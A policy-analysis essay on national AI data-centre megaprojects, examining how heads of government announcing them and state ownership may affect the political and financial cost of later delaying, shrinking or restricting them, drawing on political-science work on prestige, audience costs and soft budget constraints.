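# Government prestige and state ownership in national AI infrastructure projects

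## What national AI megaprojects are, and what restraint would mean

National AI megaprojects are very large computing sites for artificial intelligence that governments promote as national projects. Since January 2025, presidents, prime ministers and ruling families have announced several of them in person: Stargate in the United States, the UAE-US campus in Abu Dhabi, and national programmes in Britain, France, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. States own some of these sites, and companies own many of the others. For the company-owned sites, politicians mostly just announced the project, though governments sometimes also provided land, permits or tax relief.

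Who backs and owns a site matters if somebody later wants to slow it down, shrink it or limit what runs on it. A private investor who changes course loses money, while a president may also lose prestige. A state that owns the site may find stopping either harder or much easier than a company would, and there is little evidence so far to settle which.

### What a gigawatt buys, and who pays for it

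An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of chips. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the standard unit as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 graphics processors, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. Each cabinet draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which takes it to chillers outside. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips, buildings and electricity that people use to train and run AI models. Because every chip needs power, people usually give the size of a site in megawatts or gigawatts.

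A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, and can power somewhat fewer than ten thousand of those cabinets. By Epoch AI's figures, a site drawing that much would use less than 0.2% of American power but about 3% of Britain's. A government would notice a project that needed 3% of its country's electricity, which is probably one practical reason heads of government attend these launches.

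Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of building a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, costs about $32 billion and takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build.

The company that trains AI models often owns neither the building nor the chips. One example is Lake Mariner, a site in New York State that will serve the AI developer Anthropic. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how institutional investors lent $3.2 billion to the project companies that own the buildings, which belong to the site's developer, TeraWulf. A cloud firm called Fluidstack rents the finished capacity for an initial ten years and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to step in if Fluidstack stops paying. The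 lenders financed unfinished buildings because Fluidstack had already signed an offtake agreement, a contract in which a customer commits to rent or buy capacity before it exists. Anyone who wanted to stop Lake Mariner would have to deal with all five parties and their contracts.

In a national AI megaproject, a government can lend, own, rent or guarantee, or it can provide only land and a tax credit. It can also own a system that someone else runs. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, owns a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" that the American company Oracle operates.

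### How many there are, and why governments want them

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to have AI chips, models or data under its own jurisdiction or control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of projects that governments back with real resources. The index had one project in January 2023. By mid-2026 it had 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of these projects, 41 were new in the preceding six months, and four-fifths of the new ones involved computing infrastructure.

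Most of the projects in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) are too small to be megaprojects. Its methodology sets a floor of only $2 million in public contributions for infrastructure with a disclosed budget, and the list goes down to a university cluster in Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. Forty percent of the countries back only one project each. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. The index excludes the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power for the most capable AI, so it does not cover Stargate, the best-known project.

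Prestige is only one reason to build. CNAS lists security (keeping sensitive data at home, and access to advanced systems for defence and intelligence), economic growth, culture and language, and a desire for autonomy, out of fear of depending on America or China. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) includes soft power, the motive closest to prestige, in its own list. A single country can also have several motives. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) traces the UAE's ambitions to falling oil revenues, the wish for new sources of influence, and worry about getting caught between Washington and Beijing.

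Suppliers have their own reasons to promote sovereign AI. Nvidia, the American firm whose chips go into 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, has promoted it since 2023. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, complained in London that Britain had a large AI industry but no infrastructure of its own. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called this somewhat self-serving, since any infrastructure Britain built would consist largely of Nvidia's chips. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, point out that Nvidia has also lobbied Japan's government to generate more power for AI. They compare Nvidia's talk of partnership with that of Aramco when it was an American oil company in Saudi Arabia, telling stories of modernisation that suited both the firm and the monarchy.

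PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue more than tripled in its third-quarter results. The Trump administration also promotes such sales. CNAS (2026) notes that the administration has argued that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best in class technology", which in practice means buying American. Part of what a leader announces is revenue that a supplier is counting on, so the supplier, like the leader, loses if the project shrinks.

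### Promises, contracts and running machines

Headline figures for these projects are nearly useless unless the reader knows whether they describe announced, committed or operating capacity. Announced capacity has been promised in a press release, committed capacity is backed by binding contracts and budgets, and operating capacity is already running.

CNAS uses a finer scale (announced, in procurement, in development, operational) and does not count projects backed only by a verbal endorsement or a "strategic partnership" press release. It still warns that announced projects may never materialise, and it counts a project as operational once part of the service is available. Its spending totals combine roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not reliably separate them. The UAE and Japan therefore lead a ranking of promised and actual spending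 combined, which may not match what either has built.

A promise of size can also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. At that rate, the record rises about fivefold during a two-year build, so a leader who announces the world's largest site may well open one that is far from the largest. Even a site built to its planned size can miss the record if it opens late.

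### Two kinds of restraint

Restraint on building means delaying, shrinking or cancelling a computing site. For example, the developer Crusoe shrank its plan for the Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Restraint on use means limiting what anyone may train or run on computing sites, whether or not those sites get built. Examples would be a legal cap on the size of training runs and a requirement that developers get a licence before running a dangerous model.

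A government need not own AI infrastructure to restrain its use. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips. Joshi reports that India's rules on governance and data storage will apply to it, even though its owner is in the United Arab Emirates.

The cost of each kind of restraint depends on when it is imposed. Cancelling a building before anyone signs a contract is embarrassing but costs little. Switching off the machines once they are in place is very expensive, because most of the costs continue. Epoch AI models a typical one-gigawatt American site at about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers at 71% utilisation) imply that electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, so an owner who had to shut the site completely would save around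 7% of the yearly bill. Most of the rest pays for hardware that loses its value within a few years. A rule that barred only certain training runs would cost the owner far less, since the same chips could earn money on other work.

The public record will also be much better on restraint in building than on the other kind. Satellite images show whether chillers are going up beside a building, but not what runs inside, and Epoch AI concedes that it often does not know for sure who is using a finished site.

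A delay that nobody chose, such as a grid connection arriving two years late, is hardly restraint. Such delays are still worth studying because they show whether a leader suffers when a promised site fails to appear. The reversal cost of an announced project is the money, contracts, approval and standing that a decision-maker loses by stopping or restricting it.

### Who announced it, and who owns it

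The government does not necessarily own a site that a president unveils, though people tend to assume it does. The table lists announcement and ownership separately, with one example for each combination.

| | The state owns it | Companies own it |
|---|---|---|
| **A head of government announced it** | Humain's data centres, Saudi Arabia | Stargate, United States |
| **No head of government announced it** | 1HealthAI, Spain | Lake Mariner, United States |

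Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and the crown prince, who is also prime minister, launched it. 1HealthAI is a planned health-research system at a computing centre in Galicia that the regional government co-owns with Spain's national research council, and a minister spoke for it. Most projects fall in the right-hand column, probably in the bottom cell. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that most of the 500 systems in an Epoch AI study are privately owned.

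The Gulf projects can't be sorted precisely into "state" and "private". Joshi's essay, for example, describes G42 in one place as state-owned and in another as a private company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Both descriptions are partly right.

### Three rival claims

One view, called the lock-in claim here, is that announcement and ownership both make restraint harder. A leader who backs down from a public commitment ends up with less approval than if they had never made it, and the difference is called an audience cost. A state that has already spent money on a half-built site is inclined to spend more, and managers who expect this have what economists call a soft budget constraint. If the lock-in claim is right, a troubled flagship project should get more money, a later deadline or a new name where a company would have abandoned it.

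The off-switch claim is nearly the opposite, that state ownership makes a project easier to stop. To halt a private site, a government has to legislate, litigate or buy people out, while lenders and tenants defend their contracts. A ministry or state fund that owns the site can order the halt itself, though it may still owe suppliers money.

Another claim is that announcements are cheap talk and only contracts bind anyone. On this account, a launch gets a day of coverage, few people check three years later, and officials let the plan lapse. If this is right, a lot of announced capacity will never become committed capacity, and no politician will suffer politically for the gap.

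The off-switch and cheap-talk claims could both be true, and then the lock-in claim would fail completely. Or leaders might suffer serious political damage for dropping an announced project, even if state ownership makes the project easy to stop. The answer could also differ between building and use. A prime minister might quietly drop a planned site but fight hard against a rule limiting what runs on a site he had opened.

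All of this is hard to test because there are few cases and leaders choose which projects to announce. They presumably prefer projects that already look likely to go ahead, so a high survival rate among announced sites would prove little. Announced sites also tend to be enormous. Abilene costs over 300 times as much as the $97.1 million budget for 1HealthAI, so size alone might explain a difference in how the two fare. Most of the flagships are also young. The first were announced in 2025 and construction takes around two years, so many have not reached the point at which stopping would hurt most.

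Projects that are abandoned quietly are easy to miss. CNAS lists cancellations among the reasons it updates its index, but its August 2026 summary reports only additions. Motives are also hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that refuses to stop a site may be protecting its leader's reputation, its data or a few thousand jobs.

The largest gap is that hardly any government reversal so far has been made for AI safety reasons. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that chips from China's Huawei would power its national AI system, then quickly retracted the plan under American pressure, as Dale recounts. Britain cut promised AI funding and restored money less than a year later, in a dispute over budgets. Such cases can show whether a government survives backing down, but using them to predict what a government would do about a dangerous model running at its own flagship site means extrapolating,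 probably a long way.

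## What leaders gain by announcing and lose by reversing

The lock-in claim assumes that a leader gains something by announcing a computing site and would lose at least as much by backing out. Political scientists have studied both the gain and the loss, mostly in other settings. They have examined how moon landings and nuclear weapons affect a country's standing abroad, how factories and federal grants affect votes at home, and what leaders lose by backing down from military threats. Almost none of the evidence concerns data centres, so its value here depends on how well it applies to them.

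### Standing abroad

In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, the political scientist Barry O'Neill proposes a tighter definition of prestige than the loose sense of being admired. A country has prestige when the members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power in the group. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* distinguishes prestige from quality, which means being accomplished, and from reputation, which means that others think the country is accomplished. Prestige roughly means that each member of the group thinks the other members believe this too. If every government privately admired a country's engineers but assumed that no other government did, the country would have a reputation but no prestige.

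When an achievement is a matter of degree, it is hard for people to know what others believe about it. Literacy, for example, can rise for decades without a moment when everyone notices. The essay reports that a search of databases of historical studies found that countries won prestige for achievements with a clear public threshold: possessing aircraft carriers or a supersonic airliner, being first up Everest, or having the fastest train or the tallest building.

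Leaders may like superlatives such as "the largest in the world" and "the first gigawatt" at these launches because a project either meets them or doesn't, whereas megawatts are a matter of degree. If so, the prestige at risk from a cut depends on whether the project keeps its superlative. A leader could trim a record-breaking site by a fifth and lose almost no prestige if it stayed the largest, while a much smaller cut that dropped it to second place would hurt. But records for site size fall so fast that this sort of prestige expires quickly even if nobody holds back.

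Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige* that many seemingly wasteful government purchases are Veblen goods, which people want more as the price rises because the price confers status. Her examples include flashy space programmes and weapons that a country neither needs nor can maintain. An Independent Institute review of the book applies the idea to Donald Trump's 2018 announcement of a Space Force, which he said would be "great for the psyche of our country". A rising bill is therefore a weaker reason to stop such a project than an ordinary one, and may be no reason at all.

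Musgrave and Nexon describe a similar pattern among leading powers in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*. They compare the American Apollo programme with the treasure fleets that Ming China sent to the Indian Ocean from 1405. In both cases, they argue, worries about legitimacy led a dominant state to spend heavily to win in an arena of high symbolic value, though it expected little military or economic return.

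Both projects ended under later leaders than the ones who launched them. John F. Kennedy committed the United States to the moon in 1961, and Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1972, after six crewed landings. The Ming voyages ended for good after 1433. So even a project as prestigious as Apollo was not a permanent commitment. But Nixon could cancel it more easily because astronauts had already met Kennedy's goal, which a president cancelling in 1967 would have had to abandon.

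Applied to computing sites, this suggests that leaders lose the most prestige if they stop a project after announcing it but before opening it. Once a leader has opened the country's first gigawatt site, closing it later doesn't erase the credit for being first. The financial cost of stopping, however, is higher after the opening. The same reasoning also suggests that leaders lose less prestige by limiting how a site is used than by limiting what is built, because a site that bars some training runs is still as large as promised.

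A rival can make it harder for leaders to back out of a project. Barnhart (2013), a doctoral dissertation covering the Scramble for Africa and the nuclear arms race, found that states were more willing to spend on prestige after a recent public humiliation. When such a state was close enough in influence to the dominant power, that power matched its spending and a race followed. On this account, a government that felt humiliated by another country's lead in AI would be unlikely to show restraint.

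Mercer (2017) argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* that states mostly fool themselves about their prestige, because policymakers judge it by their own pride or shame instead of checking what other governments think. They also discount other states' prestige, so no state really gains the admiration it seeks. His evidence comes from a single war, the South African (Boer) War. Even if he is right, a leader who mistakes pride for prestige will still feel that cancelling a project would lose prestige, and the leader makes the decision. But an aide could then truthfully tell the leader that foreign governments won't much care.

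### Votes at home

Credit claiming is a politician's effort to convince voters that he or she caused something they value. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) assume that constituents lack the information and motivation to give credit in proportion to the money spent. In their experiments, how often a legislator claimed credit for local spending mattered more than how much money the messages mentioned.

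A leader who announces the same computing site at the signing, the groundbreaking and the opening may therefore gain more than one who announces it once with a bigger number. Most of those announcements come before the site is running, so the leader receives much of the credit before then. This favours the cheap-talk claim, at least about what leaders gain.

Voters may ignore the sums because they can't tell what counts as large. In a survey experiment described by Brown University's Watson Institute, Eric Patashnik and co-authors told subjects how a legislator's grant compared with that year's average. Subjects given this benchmark responded strongly to size, and they punished a below-average grant more than they rewarded an above-average one. Few voters know whether 500 megawatts is a lot, so a leader could probably shrink a site unnoticed until an opponent or a newspaper pointed out that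 the neighbouring country's was twice as big.

Many credit claims have no effect on voters. *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) notes that constituents show little awareness of how effective their representatives are, and that effective lawmakers do no better in general elections. It considers two possible explanations, that voters don't believe lawmakers' claims or that they never see them. A president has less trouble than a legislator getting claims seen, but may have more trouble getting them believed because the claims are so much larger.

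Grants are public money, whereas many AI megaprojects are private investments that a politician helped to attract. The closest evidence on such projects is an experiment by Jensen, Malesky and colleagues in *Pass the Bucks*. In October 2009 they asked 1,974 Americans to imagine that their state was competing for a factory with 1,000 jobs. Each respondent read one of four versions, in which the state won or lost the factory and the governor had or had not offered larger tax breaks than rival states. Respondents then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the governor.

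Winning the factory mattered most to voters. When the governor did not outbid rivals, the predicted share of voters who would be more likely to vote for the governor was about 35% if the state won the factory and 14.5% if it lost. Outbidding rivals added almost nothing if the state won (an average score of 3.38 against 3.37 on a five-point scale). If the state lost, outbidding raised the share by about five percentage points, and by more than ten among independent voters. Jensen and colleagues conclude that voters give politicians credit for trying, and that a governor facing re-election has little to lose by making an offer.

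A further analysis, which the authors call speculative because they had not planned it, found that the bonus for a losing effort was statistically significant only for governors with approval below 50%. Unpopular leaders may gain the most from a grand announcement, and possibly risk the least if the project never happens. *Incentives to pander* (Jensen and Malesky, 2018) extends the argument to voters in Canada and Britain and to politicians' use of incentives in Vietnam and Russia, so the theory isn't purely American.

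Voters are more selective about projects than this suggests. Jud (2023), in *Beyond Pandering*, repeated the design with 1,999 Americans but described the project to them. Some read about an innovative German drug company that would create many well-paid jobs and hire only locals. Others read about a Chinese logistics firm with a history of bribery, whose warehouse would provide 40 jobs. Respondents rated their local council's decision on tax breaks from 0 to 10.

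| | Council outbid its rivals | Council offered less |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug factory** | 6.61 | 6.19 |
| **Warehouse** | 4.34 | 4.38 |

The kind of project changed the rating by about two points, while generosity changed it by less than half a point, and only for the factory. In a second experiment with the same respondents, Jud varied each feature of a project separately. Hiring locals and the company's reputation had the largest effects on support. The size of the investment did not strongly affect it, and if anything people slightly preferred smaller sums.

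AI megaprojects do badly on this list. Their announcements lead with the sum of money, which did not impress respondents, and they need few people once built. Jud names a data centre in a rural town as an example of a project unlikely to bring large local benefits, though he did not test one. Lenoir, North Carolina, once offered about $250 million over 30 years for a Google server farm, or roughly $1 million per employee, according to a Cato Institute review of Jensen and Malesky's book. Unlike a town council, a national leader may be promising pride or security more than jobs. But people who live near a site could easily dislike it from the start, and cancelling it would then please them.

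It is also unclear how far politicians act on these rewards. For *Electoral Institutions and Electoral Cycles in Investment Incentives* (2020), Jensen, Findley and Nielson set up a real consultancy and asked more than 3,000 American municipalities for incentives on behalf of a fictional investor. If officials made offers mainly to win votes, they should have offered more before elections, but overall there was no significant difference.

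### Why backing down might cost more than staying silent

The theory of audience costs comes from the study of war. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, wanted to explain how a government can convince a rival that it is willing to fight. He assumes that two states are in a dispute and that neither knows how far the other will go. Each wants the other to give way, so each has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight. A private threat therefore conveys little, because a bluffing leader would make the same one.

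A public threat is different because the leader's own citizens hear it. If they punish leaders who threaten and then retreat, bluffing becomes riskier and fewer leaders will do it, so a rival should take the threat more seriously. In Fearon's model, the punishment also grows as the crisis escalates, so a leader who stays in has more and more to lose by backing down.

Suppose, for example, that war is worth −10 to a leader and giving way quietly on the first day is worth 0, so the leader would rather give way. After weeks of public threats, the audience cost has reached 12. Giving way is now worth −12, so the leader prefers war, even though war is still worth −10. A rival who can see this has good reason to give way first. Fearon argued that democratic leaders face stronger audiences than autocrats and so can make more convincing threats.

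Being locked in helps the leader in this story because the rival retreats. A data centre project has no such rival. The nearest equivalent is probably a lender or chip supplier who fears that the government will withdraw the project's land, power or permits in three years. A president's public promise might reassure them for the same reason that a public threat impresses a rival. But the difficulty of going back on that promise, which reassures the lender, would also make a later safety restriction harder to impose.

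### What the experiments found

Audience costs, the penalties leaders face for publicly backing down, are hard to observe in practice. If they are large, leaders will avoid making threats they might have to drop, so few will be punished. A historian who finds hardly any punished leaders can't tell whether the penalties are mild or so severe that nobody risks them. The same problem will affect any count of cancelled AI megaprojects.

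In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) reported a survey experiment on more than a thousand American adults. Everyone read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, so the two versions differed only in the broken threat. The president's handling of the situation drew disapproval from 33% of those who read the first version and 49% of those who read the second, an audience cost of 16 points. Tomz found larger audience costs when the president had escalated further before backing down.

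Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) pointed out in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that part of that may be punishment for the threat itself, which some people oppose whether or not the president carries it out. They compared Tomz's two situations with a third, in which the president threatens force and follows through. Suppose approval is 60% for staying out, 52% for threatening and fighting, and 44% for threatening and retreating (these numbers are invented). The usual method would give an audience cost of 16 points. But 8 of those points, the drop from 60 to 52, come from dislike of the belligerent policy, and only the other 8 come from dislike of inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the standard experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two depends on who the leader's supporters are.

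Voters who never wanted a site built will think less of the leader when it is announced, and cancelling it may win some of them back. Only voters' dislike of inconsistency makes reversing more politically damaging than carrying on.

Leaders can also limit the loss of approval by explaining why they changed course. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, 2012) reports an experiment in which respondents read about a president who dropped a threat. He lost much less approval when he justified the reversal with new information than when he did not. Voters apparently value competence in a leader more than rigid consistency, and changing course on new facts can look competent.

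In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Jessica Weeks (2008) argued that elites can also punish an autocrat for backing down, provided that they are able and willing to coordinate against the ruler, they dislike the retreat, and foreigners can see all this. In her data on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. Personalist dictators, whom nobody around them could remove, were less able to signal resolve. She counted monarchies among the regimes with such elites if the ruling family can discipline the monarch. A Gulf ruler may therefore face punishment from a few dozen relatives if a megaproject fails.

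Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) doubt that this mechanism matters much outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound*, they examined post-war crises and found little sign of it. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat. Publics care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Citizens who worry about national honour will resent a humiliating retreat even if the leader never made an explicit threat.

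Their objection about vagueness probably applies even more strongly to AI announcements, because the leader controls the wording and is not responding to a crisis. A promise of "up to" five gigawatts "over the coming years", with investment that partners "intend" to make, would be hard to break. A launch that named a site, a capacity and an opening date would be more likely to create real audience costs.

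### From threats to building sites

The basic idea of an audience cost applies to construction as well as war. The excuse of new information should also apply, since it depends on how voters judge competence. Other parts of the theory fit construction poorly. A military crisis lasts weeks and dominates the news, while a data centre takes years and most people forget about it. When a leader backs down in a military crisis, the invader also visibly wins. Cancelling a computing site produces no such visible winner, though an opposition party may well say that a rival country has won.

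Blame is also harder to assign. Only the president could have sent the troops, whereas a delayed site could be the fault of the developer, the grid operator, a lender or a planning court. Voters may be more forgiving in such cases. In the factory experiment, they partly forgave a governor whose generous offer failed, but the investor had made the final choice. A leader who personally orders a halt for safety reasons has nobody else to blame, so restraint may be more politically damaging than failure.

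The factory experiment can't measure the size of an audience cost either. Measuring it would require comparing a project that a government announced and then cancelled with one it never announced, and Jensen and colleagues had no group whose state never competed for the factory. The 20-point gap between winning and losing the factory includes both disappointment at the lost jobs and any judgement of the governor.

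Experiments on domestic and economic policy have produced broadly similar results to the military ones. Stephen Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked Americans about trade restrictions and told some of them that the restrictions would break an international agreement. People with firm views on trade mostly judged the policy, and the broken promise mattered more to those without firm views. A large share of the public may still lack firm views on AI data centres. Elin Naurin, Stuart Soroka and Niels Markwat (2019), in *Asymmetric Accountability*, found that voters punish broken election pledges more than they reward kept ones, which matches the lopsided reaction to below-average grants.

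Actual reversals show that what leaders lose by backing out depends heavily on whether people wanted the project. In 2021 the Chinese company Fufeng announced a $700 million corn mill in Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the city council offered it a 90% discount on local property taxes. As Jud recounts, residents objected to the waste water, farmers to unfair competition, and others to the risk of Chinese spying. The council came under pressure to reverse and stopped the project in February 2023, when keeping its word would have done it more harm than backing out.

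In Wisconsin, the electronics firm Foxconn promised a $10 billion factory complex with 13,000 jobs, and the state promised it about $4 billion in incentives. A poll found that 46% of residents opposed the deal and 38% supported it. By December 2022, Foxconn employed around 1,000 people there. Jud treats the episode as a failure to deliver, but it is hard to say how much of any anger was about the shortfall and how much was about the original deal.

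### When leaders convince themselves

Audience costs come from other people, but Barry Staw studied the decision-maker's own psychology in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play an executive allocating research money to one of two company divisions. Some made the first allocation themselves, and others read that a predecessor had made it. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to split $20 million between the two divisions.

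Students who had made the first choice and then heard that it had failed gave the failing division about $13 million. In the other three groups, the chosen division got roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. The extra spending appeared only when students had both made the choice and received bad news. Staw interpreted this as people trying to justify their earlier decision by spending more to make it succeed.

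The students were playing with imaginary money and, unlike prime ministers, had no officials, auditors or cabinet colleagues to argue with them. The result still matters for announced sites because it doesn't depend on voters. A leader could keep funding a failing project that the public had forgotten, purely from reluctance to admit a mistake. That reluctance is personal to the leader, whereas a state owner's habit of rescuing its projects may continue under any leader.

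### A condition for stopping

A simple condition puts these pieces together. A leader stops a project when

H > M + (1 − e) × A.

H, M and A are measured in points of approval. H is the political benefit of avoiding harm by stopping, roughly the chance that the site leads to serious harm multiplied by the approval the leader would lose if it did. M is the approval the leader would lose for throwing away money and contracts. A is the approval the leader would lose by reversing without an excuse, and e is the share of A that new evidence excuses, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

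The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the leader sees a 20% chance of serious harm and rates that harm at 20 points, so the expected harm, H, is 4 points. Reversing would lose the leader 2 points through contracts and wasted money, and 6 through the broken promise.

| Who decides, and when | H | M | Lost approval after any excuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announcer, with no new evidence | 4 | 2 | 6 | Keeps building |
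| The announcer, after an accident that excuses three-quarters of the loss | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | Stops |
| A successor, with no new evidence | 4 | 2 | 1 | Stops |
| A successor, when the site is nearly finished | 4 | 5 | 1 | Keeps building |

H measures political benefit, which can be far smaller than the harm itself. Damage that falls on foreigners, or that comes after the leader has left office, adds little to H. Voters also can't see a disaster that never happened, so a leader who prevents one by cancelling a site may be blamed for the cancellation and get no credit. M can be small for a narrow restriction on use, which is one more reason to expect leaders to accept limits on some training runs before they agree to cancel a building.

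The first prediction is that a successor loses less support by reversing a project than the leader who announced it would. Voters have less inconsistency to punish because the successor didn't make the promise, and a successor from a rival party might even gain from dropping it. Consistent with this, the students in Staw's study who inherited a failing choice did not put extra money into it. Nixon's ending of Apollo fits only loosely, because the landings had already succeeded. The prediction holds only when both leaders face the same financial cost, as the last row of the table shows, and successors usually take office after more has been built. A successor who has reopened, renamed or praised the project also becomes an announcer and loses this advantage.

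The second prediction is that a visible accident reduces what a leader loses by reversing. It supplies the new information that excused presidents in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment. It would probably also raise H. If the leader's estimate of the danger went from 20% to 35%, H would go from 4 to 7. Visibility matters because voters have to know about the evidence before they can accept it as an excuse. Unlike a technical report that moves a risk estimate by a few points, an accident is the kind of clear public line that creates prestige. Leaders may therefore have this excuse only after the harm has happened, which would make governments less likely to act on early warnings.

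Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear reactors in 2010. Within days of the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, she suspended the extension, and parliament soon voted to close every reactor by 2022. Her party lost control of the state of Baden-Württemberg that March, but she won the next federal election comfortably. Many Germans had disliked nuclear power long before Fukushima, so her reversal brought policy closer to what they wanted. A leader whose voters loved the project would have had a harder time abandoning it.

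The Fukushima accident also happened at somebody else's plant. Staw's result suggests that an accident at a leader's own flagship could at first have the opposite effect, because students spent more when they were personally responsible and the news was bad. Voters might be ready to excuse a reversal while the leader was still insisting that the site was safe. Taken together, the two predictions imply that the leader most likely to stop is one who did not announce the site and who takes office soon after a public failure.

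## What changes when the state owns the project

A new leader can usually drop a predecessor's promise fairly easily, but if a ministry or state fund owns a computing site, each new government inherits its bills, income and staff, along with the legal power to close it. Economists who study such projects have mostly worried that governments keep paying for bad ones.

### The soft budget constraint

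In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist firms could lose money year after year and survive because the state covered their losses. Managers who expected this had little reason to watch their costs. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 2014) traces the idea to 1976 and argues against applying it only to rescues of socialist firms. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives a capitalist example, the American government's bailout of savings and loan banks.

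*Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines a soft budget as one where an enterprise can later extract more from its funder than the funder would have thought efficient at the start. Suppose a government sets aside $5 billion for a loss-making computing site. The site's budget is soft if its managers can later get another $3 billion that the government would have refused at the outset. If the government spends exactly $5 billion, the budget is hard, even if the site was a bad investment.

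One explanation is that socialist governments had a political goal of full employment. But Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can have the same problem. In their model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. A fast project takes one stage and makes a profit, while a slow one takes two. The manager knows from the start which kind it is, but the bank finds out only after paying for the first stage.

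Suppose each stage costs $1 billion, and a slow project returns $1.3 billion after two stages. The project loses $0.7 billion overall, so no bank would knowingly start it. Once the bank has spent the first billion, though, stopping means losing all of it. The second stage costs another $1 billion and brings in $1.3 billion, a gain of $0.3 billion, so a bank that can afford to continue does so. This bank is calculating correctly, unlike the students in Staw's experiment, who put extra money into their own failed choices.

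The manager can predict this. The manager gains personally from finishing a project, for example through a better reputation, but would rather never start one than have to abandon it. If the bank always cancelled slow projects, the manager wouldn't propose one. The bank would therefore like to promise never to pay for a second stage, but nobody would believe it, because when the time came both sides would want to break the promise. This problem arises with any project whose final return is more than the cost of the second stage but less than the cost of both stages.

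Dewatripont and Maskin then split the money between two banks with $1 billion each. The bank that pays for stage one has nothing left, so the manager must ask the second bank to pay for stage two. The project's return depends on how closely the first bank supervised the work, which the second bank can't observe.

This can stop the project, as an invented example shows. Suppose a finished slow project either sells for $3.25 billion or is worthless. A single bank would spend $1.3 billion on supervision to get an 80% chance of a sale, which leaves the same $1.3 billion as before (0.8 × 3.25 − 1.3). A new lender expecting an 80% chance of a sale would want $1.25 billion from it in return for lending $1 billion. The original bank would then keep only $2 billion from a sale, so it would spend less on supervision. If supervision costs rise with the square of the chance of success, it would aim for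 about 49%. A lender expecting 49% would want $2.03 billion, which would lead the original bank to cut supervision further, lowering the chance to about 30%. At 30%, the lender would need $3.33 billion, more than the project could ever sell for, so it would refuse to lend.

Managers with slow projects foresee this too, and don't apply. The drawback is that divided lenders will also turn down slow projects that are worth finishing. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that such lenders put too much weight on quick returns.

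The funder in this argument need not be a state. Maskin points out that the single-bank version fits a capitalist economy, because the bank alone decides whether to continue the project. A technology company that can finish a troubled data centre with its own cash is in the same position as that bank. Lake Mariner, with its separate lenders, landlord, tenant and guarantor, looks more like the version with divided lenders. A government that is short of money may be unable to rescue a troubled project.

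State funders differ in what they want. Maskin and Xu show that a government which values employment as well as profit will refinance slow projects even more readily. For example, if it values the jobs at $0.4 billion, it will pay $1 billion for a second stage that returns $0.7 billion. Maskin also describes a model by Li in which public ownership gives the enterprise's manager a say in whether a project continues. Suppose continuing would lose the state $0.2 billion but benefit the manager by $0.5 billion. The state would have to pay the manager more to agree to stop than it would save by stopping, so the project continues.

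Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI site at $44 billion per gigawatt, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If the owner of a one-gigawatt site builds the buildings and power supply first, it will have spent about $14 billion by the time it has to buy the chips. At that point, finishing a site that will lose money overall makes financial sense only if the completed site would be worth between $30 billion and $44 billion. The owner can therefore still save most of the money quite late in construction, unless it has already signed a binding order for the chips.

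### Adding harm to outsiders

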